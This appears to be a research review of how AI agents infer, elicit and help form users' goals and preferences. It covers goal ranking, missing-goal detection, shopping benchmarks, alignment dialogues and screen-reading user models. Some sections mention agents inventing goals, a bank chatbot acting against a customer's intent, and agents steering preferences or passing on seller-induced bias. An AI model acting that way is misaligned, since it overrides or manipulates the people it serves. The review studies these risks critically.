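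GOOD next removes goals that a language model classifies as irrelevant or unsafe, and goals that have ranked last for more than a set number of rounds. When nothing on the list fits, it prompts a language model for new goals. It then ranks the goals again and passes the top few to a planner, which looks for actions that help with several of them. For example, flour and eggs go into all three cakes, so the agent can put them in the cart before it knows which cake the user wants. The next round then begins, up to a limit of 20.

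### When the right goal is missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the goals on the list, even if the right one is missing. Suppose the user wants a sorbet and next says, "I'll keep it in the freezer until the guests arrive." Someone who wanted any of the three cakes would be unlikely to say this, so let's say the likelihoods are 0.001 for chocolate, 0.004 for lemon and 0.005 for carrot. Starting from the posteriors in the table, the agent raises the probability of the lemon cake from 0.62 to 0.67, even though the message should have made it doubt the whole list.

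Ma and colleagues guard against this with an extra entry, the "Unspecified Goal". For this entry, the language model plays a person without being told what that person wants. Someone with no stated goal might say almost anything, so an unexpected message can be more probable from them than from a person who wants cake. If the freezer remark has a likelihood of 0.02 under the Unspecified Goal, that entry ranks first, with two thirds of the rescaled total. GOOD then proposes new goals, and if the Unspecified Goal still ranks first afterwards, the agent takes no action that round. The Unspecified Goal is the only entry at the start of a conversation, so GOOD always proposes goals after the first message.

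The safeguard works less well when a goal on the list is nearly right. If the user wants a lemon cake without dairy and the list contains only an ordinary lemon cake, everything they say about lemons and icing is more probable from someone who wants lemon cake than from someone with no stated goal. So the Unspecified Goal stays near the bottom of the ranking, GOOD proposes nothing new, and the agent buys butter. Unless the user mentions dairy, the conversation contains no evidence that anything is wrong. Agents in *AM-Bench* often broke missing constraints in the same way.

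### The later version compares goals in pairs

The 2024 method needs the probability of words that the user wrote, not only of words the model generates. Ma and colleagues could get these probabilities only from open models, so they used Llama 3 for the ranking. The later version works with commercial models because it asks the model for judgments instead of using word probabilities. It also proposes new candidates in every round, whether or not the Unspecified Goal ranks first. Each candidate is now a list of up to eight wishes, some vague and some specific.

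There are two ways of ranking the candidates. In the simpler one, a language model picks the candidate that best fits the conversation. In the other, the model compares candidates two at a time, for 30% of the possible pairs, and says which better represents what the user wants. It may also call them equally likely or equally unlikely. An outright win adds two points to the winner's score α and two to the loser's score β, and ties count for less. Both scores start at 1. GOOD treats them as the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials:

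mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

The agent may act on a candidate when its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Three outright wins and no losses give α = 7 and β = 1, so the mean is 0.875, the variance is about 0.012, and the candidate passes. A single loss would lower the mean to 0.7, and a candidate with one loss needs eight wins to pass. The planner also receives the candidates that fall short, so it can ask about them.

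A mean of 0.875 estimates how often the candidate would beat others on the list, not the chance that the user has the goal, so a poor candidate can score well against worse ones. Two candidates can both pass, which suits lists of overlapping wishes but would be impossible if the scores were posterior probabilities of rival goals. The thresholds are fixed, so they do not change with the stakes. Ma and colleagues chose them after trying several settings on one grocery shopper, and suggest that users adjust them to the risk they are willing to take.

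### Groceries, a household robot and code

The 2024 experiments covered ten shopping tasks, such as buying ingredients for a gluten-free chocolate cake, and five tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home in which a robot can open cupboards, carry objects and cook. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with two other versions, one without a list of goals and one that kept the list but asked a language model to pick the most likely goal directly. A language model did all the scoring, and GOOD scored higher than both versions in both settings.

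The later experiments used ten shoppers and, at first, four robot users. One shopper, Zoe, is a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake, and another chooses dinner by tarot cards. The main baseline gave the planner the full conversation but no list of goals. The table shows average scores from a language-model judge, with running times in brackets.

| Task and model | Full conversation, no goal list | GOOD, picking directly | GOOD, comparing pairs |
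|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, GPT-4.1 mini | 75.5% (4 min) | 84.1% (8 min) | 80.4% (6 min) |
| Groceries, o4-mini | 78.3% (4 min) | 78.3% (43 min) | 82.7% (10 min) |
| Robot, GPT-4.1 mini | 31.5% (4 min) | 54.0% (17 min) | 66.4% (14 min) |
| Robot, o4-mini | 44.6% (4 min) | 66.8% (54 min) | 69.2% (19 min) |

The goal list helped far more in the home than in the shop. As the conversation got longer, the robot without a list often repeated useless actions or got stuck, while the robot using GOOD alternated between talking and acting. But GOOD was slower in every setting, and took at least three times as long with the robot.

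Ma and colleagues recruited people online to rate some of the GPT-4.1 mini results, using the same instructions as the judge. For groceries, people gave the baseline 65% and the two versions of GOOD 75% and 77%, a wider gap than the judge found. For the robot, people gave the baseline 44%, GOOD with paired comparisons 63% and GOOD with direct picking 62%, while the judge gave the same runs 29%, 76% and 48%. People's ratings, like the judge's, were higher when the robot kept a list of goals, but people rated the two ways of ranking that list almost equally, so the judge's preference for paired comparisons on this task deserves little weight.

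A cart with a serious mistake could still get a high score. In a revised scoring scheme for the groceries, essential ingredients count for 40% of the score, useful ones for 20%, extras for 10% and the absence of forbidden items for 30%. One forbidden item lowers that last part from 10 points to 3. If Zoe's cart held everything she needed and a bag of peanuts, it would score 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10.

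The third setting was programming. Several simulated users wanted the same function, which finds the multiples of a number within a range, but they wanted it written in different styles. One wanted very descriptive variable names, another wanted a comment on every line, and another wanted as few lines as possible. Five more tasks came from a benchmark of problems reported by users of real software, and each simulated user in these tasks had an added temperament. One answered only the first of several questions, in under 15 words, and another refused to answer anything once work had begun. Ma and colleagues report that tracking goals brought the agent closer to what users wanted in programming too, though GOOD usually needed more rounds than the baselines, and so took more time and money.

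The paper also counts readability as an advantage of GOOD, since a person can check why the agent acted. This is plausible, but the paper's measurement is weak evidence for it. The judge scored how well each system's actions could be traced to its goals, and its instructions treated the lack of an explicit goal list as a failure in itself.

### How the model expects people to talk

The likelihoods in the 2024 version are only as accurate as the language model's predictions of what people say when they want something. In the dessert example, the model gave "Nothing too sweet, please" a likelihood of 0.1 from someone who wants chocolate cake, perhaps because it associates chocolate with sugar. But one of the invented shoppers, an engineer called Gavin, wants a rich chocolate cake that isn't too sweet. If people like Gavin are common, the likelihood might be 0.4. The posteriors would then be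 0.45 for chocolate, 0.41 for lemon and 0.14 for carrot, and the agent would keep chocolate as its first choice. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the agent can't tell from the conversation which likelihood is right.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately, using science exam questions with five possible answers. They had a model write four paraphrases of each answer and put all 20 on the list as goals. For each goal, Llama 3 calculated the probability of the correct answer in its original wording. The method succeeded if a paraphrase of that answer ranked first. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 succeeded 94.4% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version 88.3%. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered these figures only to 93.2% and 86.4%.

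This mostly tested paraphrase recognition, which is easier than what GOOD has to do. Shoppers usually give indirect clues, such as mentioning a birthday or complaining about the last cake, instead of restating their goal, so the agent has to know which people tend to make such remarks.

The full experiments don't settle the matter, because GPT-4o mini wrote both the agent's questions and, from a profile, the user's replies. In the later version, the simulated user's instructions also included the topic the agent meant to raise and a request not to reveal its preferences too quickly. If language models share mistaken ideas about how shoppers talk, the simulated shoppers will talk that way and the mistake won't show up in the scores. The human raters judged finished carts and lists of actions for invented users, and none of them had shopped with the agent.

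The role-play prompt also assumes a cooperative speaker who answers the robot's questions to help it find the true goal. A real user may be watching a pan and say "sure, fine" to whatever the agent suggests. That reply should leave the ranking almost unchanged, since a distracted person would give it regardless of what they wanted, but a model that assumes helpful answers will treat it as approval. Ma and colleagues name distracted users, and users whose preferences shift because of the agent's questions, as cases for later work. Comparing goals in pairs avoids the explicit likelihoods but still depends on how the same model interprets a remark.

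### Detecting goals the user has not stated

Ranking helps only if the right goals are on the list. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find goals that a person holds but has not mentioned. In their opening example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, assuming that it will schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot immediately empties the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer misunderstood how the chatbot works, so it did not occur to them to mention the date or the card.

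To test this on problems with known answers, the researchers generated 500 planning puzzles of five standard kinds, such as stacking blocks or directing delivery trucks. The person in each puzzle had between two and six goals, and the robot's copy of those goals lacked at least one. The person also had false beliefs about the starting situation, such as that a block was already in place. The language model received the robot's goals, the real situation, the situation as the person imagined it, and the steps the person expected the robot to take. The expected steps gave clues to the missing goals. For example, if the person expected a rover to calibrate its camera for a certain target, they probably wanted a picture of it.

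In the first experiment, the models had to name all of the person's goals. None of them asked a question, but the prompt requested a final answer in a fixed format, which did little to encourage questions. In the second, the models wrote questions first, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered in the person's place. It had been given the true goals. The table shows how often two mid-sized open models named every goal without adding any others.

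| Puzzle | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, after questions | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivery trucks | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions clearly helped in the blocks puzzle. In the other four puzzles it made little difference to Gemma, and it made Qwen worse by more than a point in three of them. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a second wording, which stated explicitly that the robot had only some of the person's goals, asking questions improved Gemma's results in all five puzzles, including a rise from 11% to 47% in the blocks puzzle. Qwen's results improved in three puzzles and got worse in two. Some puzzles timed out in one experiment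 but not the other, so small differences mean little.

The results were poor partly because the models more often added goals the person didn't have. Under the first wording, the share of answers with at least one invented goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An agent that invents a goal could carry out a task nobody asked for. The person's stand-in was also part of the problem. It often revealed the goals by listing them, but at other times it added false statements to correct answers, or said there were no goals beyond those already listed, without taking into account that the robot's list was shorter than its own. Sikes and Sreedharan did not measure how often such errors led to wrong answers.

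A real customer could make the same mistake. If the chatbot asked whether there was anything else it should know about the rent, the customer might well say no, believing it already had their card and the date. A more specific question, such as "Shall I pay it from your current account today?", would reveal the mistaken belief. The chatbot can only ask that question if it infers that the customer may expect something different from what it is about to do.

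## When the person has not yet decided: agents that help form preferences

People often work out what they want while they compare options, learn about them or answer questions about them. Psychologists call this preference construction, as opposed to recalling a ranking the person already holds. For example, an agent can't find out what a first-time buyer prefers in a camera's sensor by asking if the buyer doesn't know what a sensor does. Sikes and Sreedharan's bank customer, by contrast, already had a preference about how to pay the rent, which a specific question could reveal.

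In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents should help users form their preferences. They object that most tests of shopping agents assume an expert user who can state a preference about any feature when asked, so the best strategy is to send the user a long list of questions. Their alternative, CoPref, models a shopper who can judge only a few features of a product at first and learns about others from the agent's messages.

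The features that the shopper can already reason about make up the preference state, S. After each message from the agent, the state can grow:

S(*t* + 1) = S(*t*) ∪ {features that the agent's message at turn *t* unlocks}

Whether a message unlocks a feature depends on what the shopper needs to form a preference about it. The three types come from the economics of information.

| Type of feature | What the shopper needs | Messages that unlock it |
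|---|---|---|
| Search (price, size) | Only a prompt | Question, example or explanation |
| Experience (a style or a mood) | A look at real options | Example |
| Credence (viscose or lyocell fabric) | Technical knowledge | Explanation |

Saracay and colleagues checked these assumptions with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, although 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that was of the same type for everyone. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it doesn't show whether these preferences would last.

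### A camera buyer and the size of the sensor

Suppose someone asks an agent for a camera under 800 euros to photograph their daughter's school concerts. Four cameras fit the budget, and one of them, D, would suit the buyer best.

| Camera | Sensor | Viewfinder |
|---|---|---|
| A | Small | No |
| B | Small | Yes |
| C | Large | No |
| D | Large | Yes |

The buyer's preference state contains only the price. If the agent recommends all four cameras and the buyer picks one at random, the buyer has a one in four chance of picking D. If the agent instead asks "What sensor size would you like?", this buyer can only reply "I don't know", which rules out none of the cameras. The question still looks ideal when measured by expected information gain, because it splits the four cameras evenly and a reliable answer is worth 1 bit.

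The agent could instead explain that a larger sensor collects more light, so photos taken in a dim hall are less grainy, but that the camera and its lenses are usually heavier and more expensive. The buyer knows the hall is dim and doesn't mind some extra weight, so they now prefer a large sensor. That leaves C and D, and the chance of picking D rises to one in two. When the agent shows the two side by side, the buyer realises they would rather look through a viewfinder than hold up a bright screen in a dark audience, and picks D.

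### Five agents and 300 simulated shoppers

To test agents on this kind of shopper, Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop from records of real people's clothing purchases at H&M, film ratings on MovieLens and book ratings on Goodreads. Each of the 300 simulated shoppers had a target, the last item the real person had bought or rated at least four stars out of five. At the start, the average shopper could judge about 4 of the 37 features that applied to their garment, 2 of the 88 for a film, or 4 of the 88 for a book.

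The agent had up to five turns of conversation to ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. It then searched a catalogue of 26,000 to 40,000 items and recommended five. The shopper, played by the language model gpt-oss-120b, picked one of the five using only the features in its preference state. The table shows how often the shopper picked the target.

| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
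| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The agents could search well enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but it averaged under 28% in the table. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations for some features.

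GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average. It usually used all five turns and showed the most examples, whereas GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said clearly. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features, even though their instructions summarised the three types of feature. The descriptions of their examples also tended to repeat features the shopper already knew about, so shoppers learned less from them than they could have. Replacing these descriptions with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 36% to 46%. Giving it the person's past ratings instead lowered the average to 24%.

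Shoppers did not always pick the target item when an agent recommended it. With clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. Some shoppers had not learned about the features that set the target apart, and some of the agents' reports left out or misstated features.

The benchmark's weakest part is how it sorts features into types. Saracay and colleagues inferred the types from purchase histories. They classed a feature as a search feature if a person had chosen it more often than its frequency in the catalogue would predict, and as a credence feature if the person had chosen it unusually rarely. This made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, though readers don't need a technical explanation to know whether they like a novelist. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the agents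 compare than of how well they would serve real shoppers.

Each shopper's target also stays fixed throughout. Once an agent unlocks a feature, the shopper always prefers the target's value, whatever the agent wrote. For example, a one-sided sales pitch for large sensors would have the same effect as a balanced explanation. Because these shoppers discover preferences that the researchers fixed in advance, CoShop can't be used to detect whether an agent steers people's preferences, although it can reward an agent for teaching.

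### What people mean by "respect"

People may not have worked out their values, just as they may not have decided what they want in a camera. Most people want others to treat them with respect, but few have worked out what that would require of a robot picking apples. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduces Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method to help people do this. It produces a reward model, which scores behaviour by how much a person would approve of it. Here the reward model is a language model with the person's explanations in its prompt, and it scores each behaviour 1 or 0.

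In the first study, 21 people watched short recordings of a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. One agent moved around, picking apples and sometimes collecting garbage. The system sorted more than 1,000 recordings into groups of similar behaviour and showed participants a typical one from each group. Participants wrote one to three sentences on whether the agent had acted respectfully and why. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed which features had influenced their judgments, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider, such as whether it helped to pick up garbage. Participants could accept or reject the guess and the suggestions, and could explain their first judgments again. Finally, the system asked them about the recording for which the reward model's score was most uncertain.

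The participants used 12 different features in all. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Some judgments depended on the order of events. For example, some participants thought it acceptable for the agent to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had entered the agent's first.

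The reward models were tested on 20 further judgments from each participant. They scored 68% on average, where chance is 50%. A version that used only the explanations people had given before the system offered its guesses and suggestions scored 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of one person's judgments. A network trained on all participants' judgments, 630 in total, scored 48%, so pooling the data removed whatever was predictable about individuals.

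The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option would kill someone. They agreed with one another more than the apple-farm participants had. The full dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but this time ordinary training did better. Networks given a list of the facts of each case scored 79% when trained on 30 of one person's judgments and 77% when trained on everyone's. The dialogue needed far fewer examples, so it is most useful when people disagree and are unwilling to judge dozens of cases.

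Several participants in the first study said that the system's suggestions had changed or sharpened their definition of respect. They judged the test recordings after the dialogue, so they may already have adopted features the system proposed. Part of the nine-point gain could therefore come from the system making people easier to predict. Blair and colleagues think people were refining their values. They may be right, but every participant received suggestions, so the study had no comparison group to show what people would have thought without them.

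### Asking people to explain themselves

An agent that supports healthy habits has to deal with preferences that change after it has learned them. In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) propose alignment dialogues, in which the agent and the user restore or maintain a match between the support and what the user needs or wants. In their example, a man called John tells the agent that he no longer likes an exercise schedule he had approved. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, and he says that he only wants more variety and would like to add swimming.

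Chen and colleagues showed scripted dialogues like this one to 13 people in two focus groups. In some versions, the agent accepted a simple reason for skipping a run, such as rain. In others, it kept asking until it reached a value, such as comfort. Most participants disliked the longer questioning, which they found annoying or irrelevant. When the agent acknowledged John's values, they thought it sounded passive-aggressive or sarcastic. They also said some of the dialogues would make them feel judged or guilty. They preferred the agent to suggest an alternative rather than simply accept that John was not going to exercise.

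These participants only read the dialogues. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 234 people chatted with a scripted agent about a health goal of their own and a situation in which they might not stick to it. One group answered a series of "why" questions. Another answered open questions about the social setting, the circumstances and their values, and a third chose from lists of possible answers on the same topics.

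| Average rating | "Why" questions | Open questions by topic | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Pride in one's achievements (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Quality of the dialogue (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Completeness of the reasons (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |

The types of dialogue did not differ statistically significantly in how much guilt and shame they caused, although Chen had expected "why" questions to cause more. People's general tendency to feel shame predicted both emotions better than the type of dialogue did. Compared with open questions by topic, "why" questions left people less proud and less satisfied with the conversation, and multiple choice gave a less complete account of their reasons. Every group had a dialogue, so the ratings do not separate guilt caused by the agent from guilt caused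 by thinking about a missed workout.

Asking "why" repeatedly also revealed few values. The last of the four "why" questions produced new information in only 27% of answers, and 29% of those mentioned a personal value. An agent may learn more about what matters to John by offering him swimming and seeing how he reacts.

### Helping or steering

An agent that helps someone form a preference can also choose which preference they form. It could tell the camera buyer about grainy photos and not mention the weight, or show them one poor cheap camera beside three good expensive ones. The buyer has no earlier opinion about sensors to compare with the new one, so they are unlikely to notice the agent's influence.

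This can happen without any intention to manipulate. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking about a preference already influences it. They point to experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told the survival rate than when told the death rate, though the odds were identical. People's stated preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

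Sellers have an incentive to exploit this. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that a shopping agent could put the user's needs ahead of the retailer's margins, but that advertising inside such conversations could become a new kind of commercial influence. Sellers may not need the agent developer's cooperation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording caused large, predictable shifts in what shopping agents chose, so an agent can pass such a bias on to the user without being designed to mislead.

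One remedy is to show alternatives, as Blair and colleagues' system did when it suggested other features to consider. This makes it harder to push a single answer, but someone still has to choose and order the alternatives. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that shopping agents favour options near the top of a list, so a shortlist that an agent draws up from a seller's page may already be skewed.

Another approach is to explain options neutrally, giving the drawbacks of a large sensor along with its benefits. The survival-rate experiments suggest that no wording is perfectly neutral, but an agent could describe the trade-off in two ways and check whether the user's answer stays the same. If the buyer wants the large sensor when the agent mentions grainy photos first and the small one when it mentions weight first, the buyer has not settled on a preference yet, and the agent should not record one.

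A more ambitious aim is to help people reach preferences that they would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran write this as a limit on the agent's behaviour:

D(τ; θ at time *T*) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time *T*, and θ is what the person prefers at that time. D measures how strongly they would then wish things had gone differently, and ε is the most regret the designers will allow. An agent that talked the buyer into a camera they regretted a month later would break the limit. But the agent has helped to shape θ, so if it persuades the buyer thoroughly enough, they will look back with approval. The limit cannot rule out manipulation by itself, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with others, such as a limit on how much conflict the agent may create between a person's short-term wants and longer-term values.

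They reject the stricter rule that an agent may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might develop. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in realistic situations it would often be the only option that does. An agent following this rule could hardly explain sensors to a buyer, because the buyer might later wish it hadn't.

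These remedies all depend on the agent's operator wanting to use them. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that the powerful could use personalised AI advisors to manipulate users. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. However, a company that earns a commission on expensive cameras has a reason not to follow it.

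### Preferences as a moving target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that fixed preferences, like those in the assistance game, are the wrong target for an assistant that works with someone over a long period. People come to want different things as they learn facts, discover what they enjoy or adapt to what is available. They can also change their preferences on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

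A partial solution is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more. This fits the camera buyer, who wanted good concert photos all along and only learned about sensors. It doesn't help when preferences change for reasons other than knowledge. When someone's wishes shrink to fit an oppressive or addictive environment, for example, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. If the agent instead serves whatever the person wants at the moment, it may shift their preferences in undesirable ways.

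Sometimes there may be no ranking to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. More questions would only pressure them into an answer. In the researchers' view, a good assistant would help the person understand the choice and then leave it to them. They propose aligning general-purpose assistants with this kind of standard for how a good assistant behaves, instead of with the user's preferences.

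The Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) similarly notes that most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values, although some kinds of preference reflect what people need better than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they would trade price against comfort. Their objection is therefore weak for an agent that books flights and much stronger for one that gives career advice.

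The proposed standard has problems of its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant, so developers have no definite target until then. Kanwal and Tran complain that most alignment work focuses on which values should count and neglects how people form and revise their values while using AI. The standard also risks paternalism, because any standard other than the user's own preferences gives the agent grounds to overrule the user.

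John's exercise agent faces this problem whenever he wants to stay at home. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the moral question of whether an agent should follow what a user wants now or what they need in the long term, but leave it open. Kanwal and Tran answer it by keeping preferences as the target but dividing them into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, the kind of person someone means to be, and broad values. John's wishes to stay dry and to be someone who exercises can then both count as his own preferences, though the agent still has to decide which to act on when it rains.

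## Learning from a person's screen and email: General User Models

An agent with access to John's calendar and messages could see how often he goes running without asking him. Most people produce such records all day, but they are scattered across many apps and rarely include the person's goals. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces the General User Model (GUM), which combines these records into one model of the user. It takes in screenshots, emails and notifications, and produces a list of plain-English statements about the person, each with a confidence score.

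### From an invitation to a suit

GUM starts from observations, which are raw records stored with their source and time. The version that reads the screen takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, then describes what is on the screen and what the user is doing.

A language model infers propositions about the user from these observations. In the paper's main example, the user receives an invitation to a friend's wedding. The proposition that the user is invited gets a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation is on the screen. The proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4, because nothing on the screen refers to a suit and the user may already own one.

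Four modules handle each observation. The first, Audit, is a privacy filter based on contextual integrity, the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. Audit checks what GUM has stored about the user's sharing habits and decides whether the user would expect GUM to store the observation. If a professor discusses course materials with colleagues but money only with their spouse, Audit lets through an email about a course and blocks a bank password.

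Propose turns the observation into propositions. For each one, the language model writes an explanation, then the proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to a maximum of 1. The prompt instructs the model to be cautious, since the user may only have glanced at an application that appears on the screen. In one example, the first author kept switching between a draft paper and a cooking video, and the model wrote "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. The model also gives each proposition a decay score for how quickly it will go out of date.

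Retrieve searches the existing list for related propositions. It ranks them by shared words, gives preference to recent ones, and avoids returning several that are nearly the same. It multiplies each proposition's relevance by

recency = exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

The paper's description of decay contradicts this formula. It gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a decay of 1.0, which it calls slow, and gives a debugging session 0.6. By the formula, the Ph.D. statement would keep 14% of its relevance after a day and the debugging statement would keep 30%. The working software presumably reverses one of the scales.

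Revise then rewrites old propositions based on new ones. When the author sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, Propose also gave that a confidence of 6. Revise merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Conflicting evidence can lower a proposition's confidence to zero. The proposition then stays on the list for the user to inspect, but searches exclude it by default.

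The language model chooses the new number directly, so this only resembles Bayesian updating, which would multiply a prior by a likelihood. If each ice cream observation alone would raise an even chance to 0.6, and the two were independent, Bayes' rule would combine them to give 0.69, well short of certainty. GUM's confidence scores therefore have to be tested on people to find out whether they mean anything.

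### Gumbo decides when to interrupt

Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, a desktop assistant that uses a GUM to offer help without being asked. When the user receives an invitation to a wedding in Chicago, Gumbo looks up related propositions, such as that the user has no suitable formal wear and is on a student's budget. It then generates five suggestions, one of which might be to search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago.

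For each suggestion, the language model estimates the probability P that the user would find it useful. It also rates three things from 1 to 10: the benefit B, the cost C₁ of an unwanted interruption, and the cost C₂ of staying silent when the user needed help. Gumbo shows the suggestion if interrupting has the higher expected value:

P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

This is the same as requiring that P exceed C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂). Suppose the suit search has a benefit of 7, an interruption cost of 5 and a silence cost of 6. The threshold is 5/18, or about 0.28, so Gumbo would show the suggestion if it estimated a 0.4 chance of it being useful. If the user has a paper due in an hour and the wedding is months away, the interruption cost might be 10 and the silence cost 2. The threshold would then be about 0.53, and Gumbo would not show the suggestion.

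The rule judges each suggestion separately, so in practice too many got through, and the researchers added a limit of one per minute. Gumbo also carries out a suggestion as far as it can without irreversible effects. For example, it can find rental shops and report back, but it should not order a suit. When the user gives a thumbs up or down, Gumbo writes the reaction as text and feeds it into the GUM like any other observation.

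### Eighteen inboxes

Shaikh and colleagues tested the propositions by having 18 people run GUM on their last 200 emails. Each person judged 30 propositions as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. Participants marked 76.15% of the full system's propositions as accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence.

The reduced versions did almost as well. Without Retrieve, 73.3% of propositions were accurate, and without Retrieve or Revise, 74.4%. Some accurate propositions would be true of most people. One participant, for example, accepted that they knew investing carries risks. The study did not test how many propositions generated from a stranger's inbox people would accept as true of themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the full system's 76% reflects knowledge of the individual. Participants did prefer the full system in side-by-side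 comparisons, where it won 62% of the time, against 46% and 42% for the reduced versions.

The full system's clearest advantage was in calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If GUM gives ten propositions a confidence of 0.6, about six should be true. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A proposition with a confidence of 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. The table shows three invented systems that each state ten propositions at each level of confidence.

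| Stated confidence | True out of 10, well calibrated | True out of 10, underconfident | True out of 10, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The first two systems get the same Brier score, although only one is well calibrated. The other system's underconfidence worsens its score, but this is offset because more of its statements are true. A Brier score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

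Looking up earlier evidence greatly improved GUM's confidence scores. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.17 with Retrieve and 0.36 without it. But a program that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18. In the later study of Gumbo, 79% of propositions were accurate and the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a program would get by answering 0.5 every time. Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated and note that its errors come mostly from underconfidence, which they prefer because an overconfident agent might impose preferences the user doesn't have. That preference is reasonable, but the underconfidence means that a confidence of 0.4 from GUM can't be read as a 40% chance that the proposition is true.

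The sample also limits the other figures. The 76% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the participants had a median age of 26 and were recruited mostly from one university. The perfect result at the highest confidence rests on few cases. If the full system's 180 propositions were spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, only 18 would be at the highest level, and a true accuracy of about 85% could still produce 18 correct out of 18.

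### Five people and an uninvited assistant

Five people then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It only observed for the first 24 hours, then began making suggestions. Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One person was moving house with a roommate, and Gumbo worked back from the move-in date to produce a schedule within their budget, even though half of the roommates' conversation was not in English. Another had been reading about a new theoretical framework, and Gumbo outlined how it might fit their research, using their usual format for such outlines.

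Two of the five participants asked to keep the assistant. With so few people, that result is consistent with anywhere from 5% to 85% of similar users wanting it. The participants also knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and one said they would never have installed the assistant without knowing and trusting the researcher.

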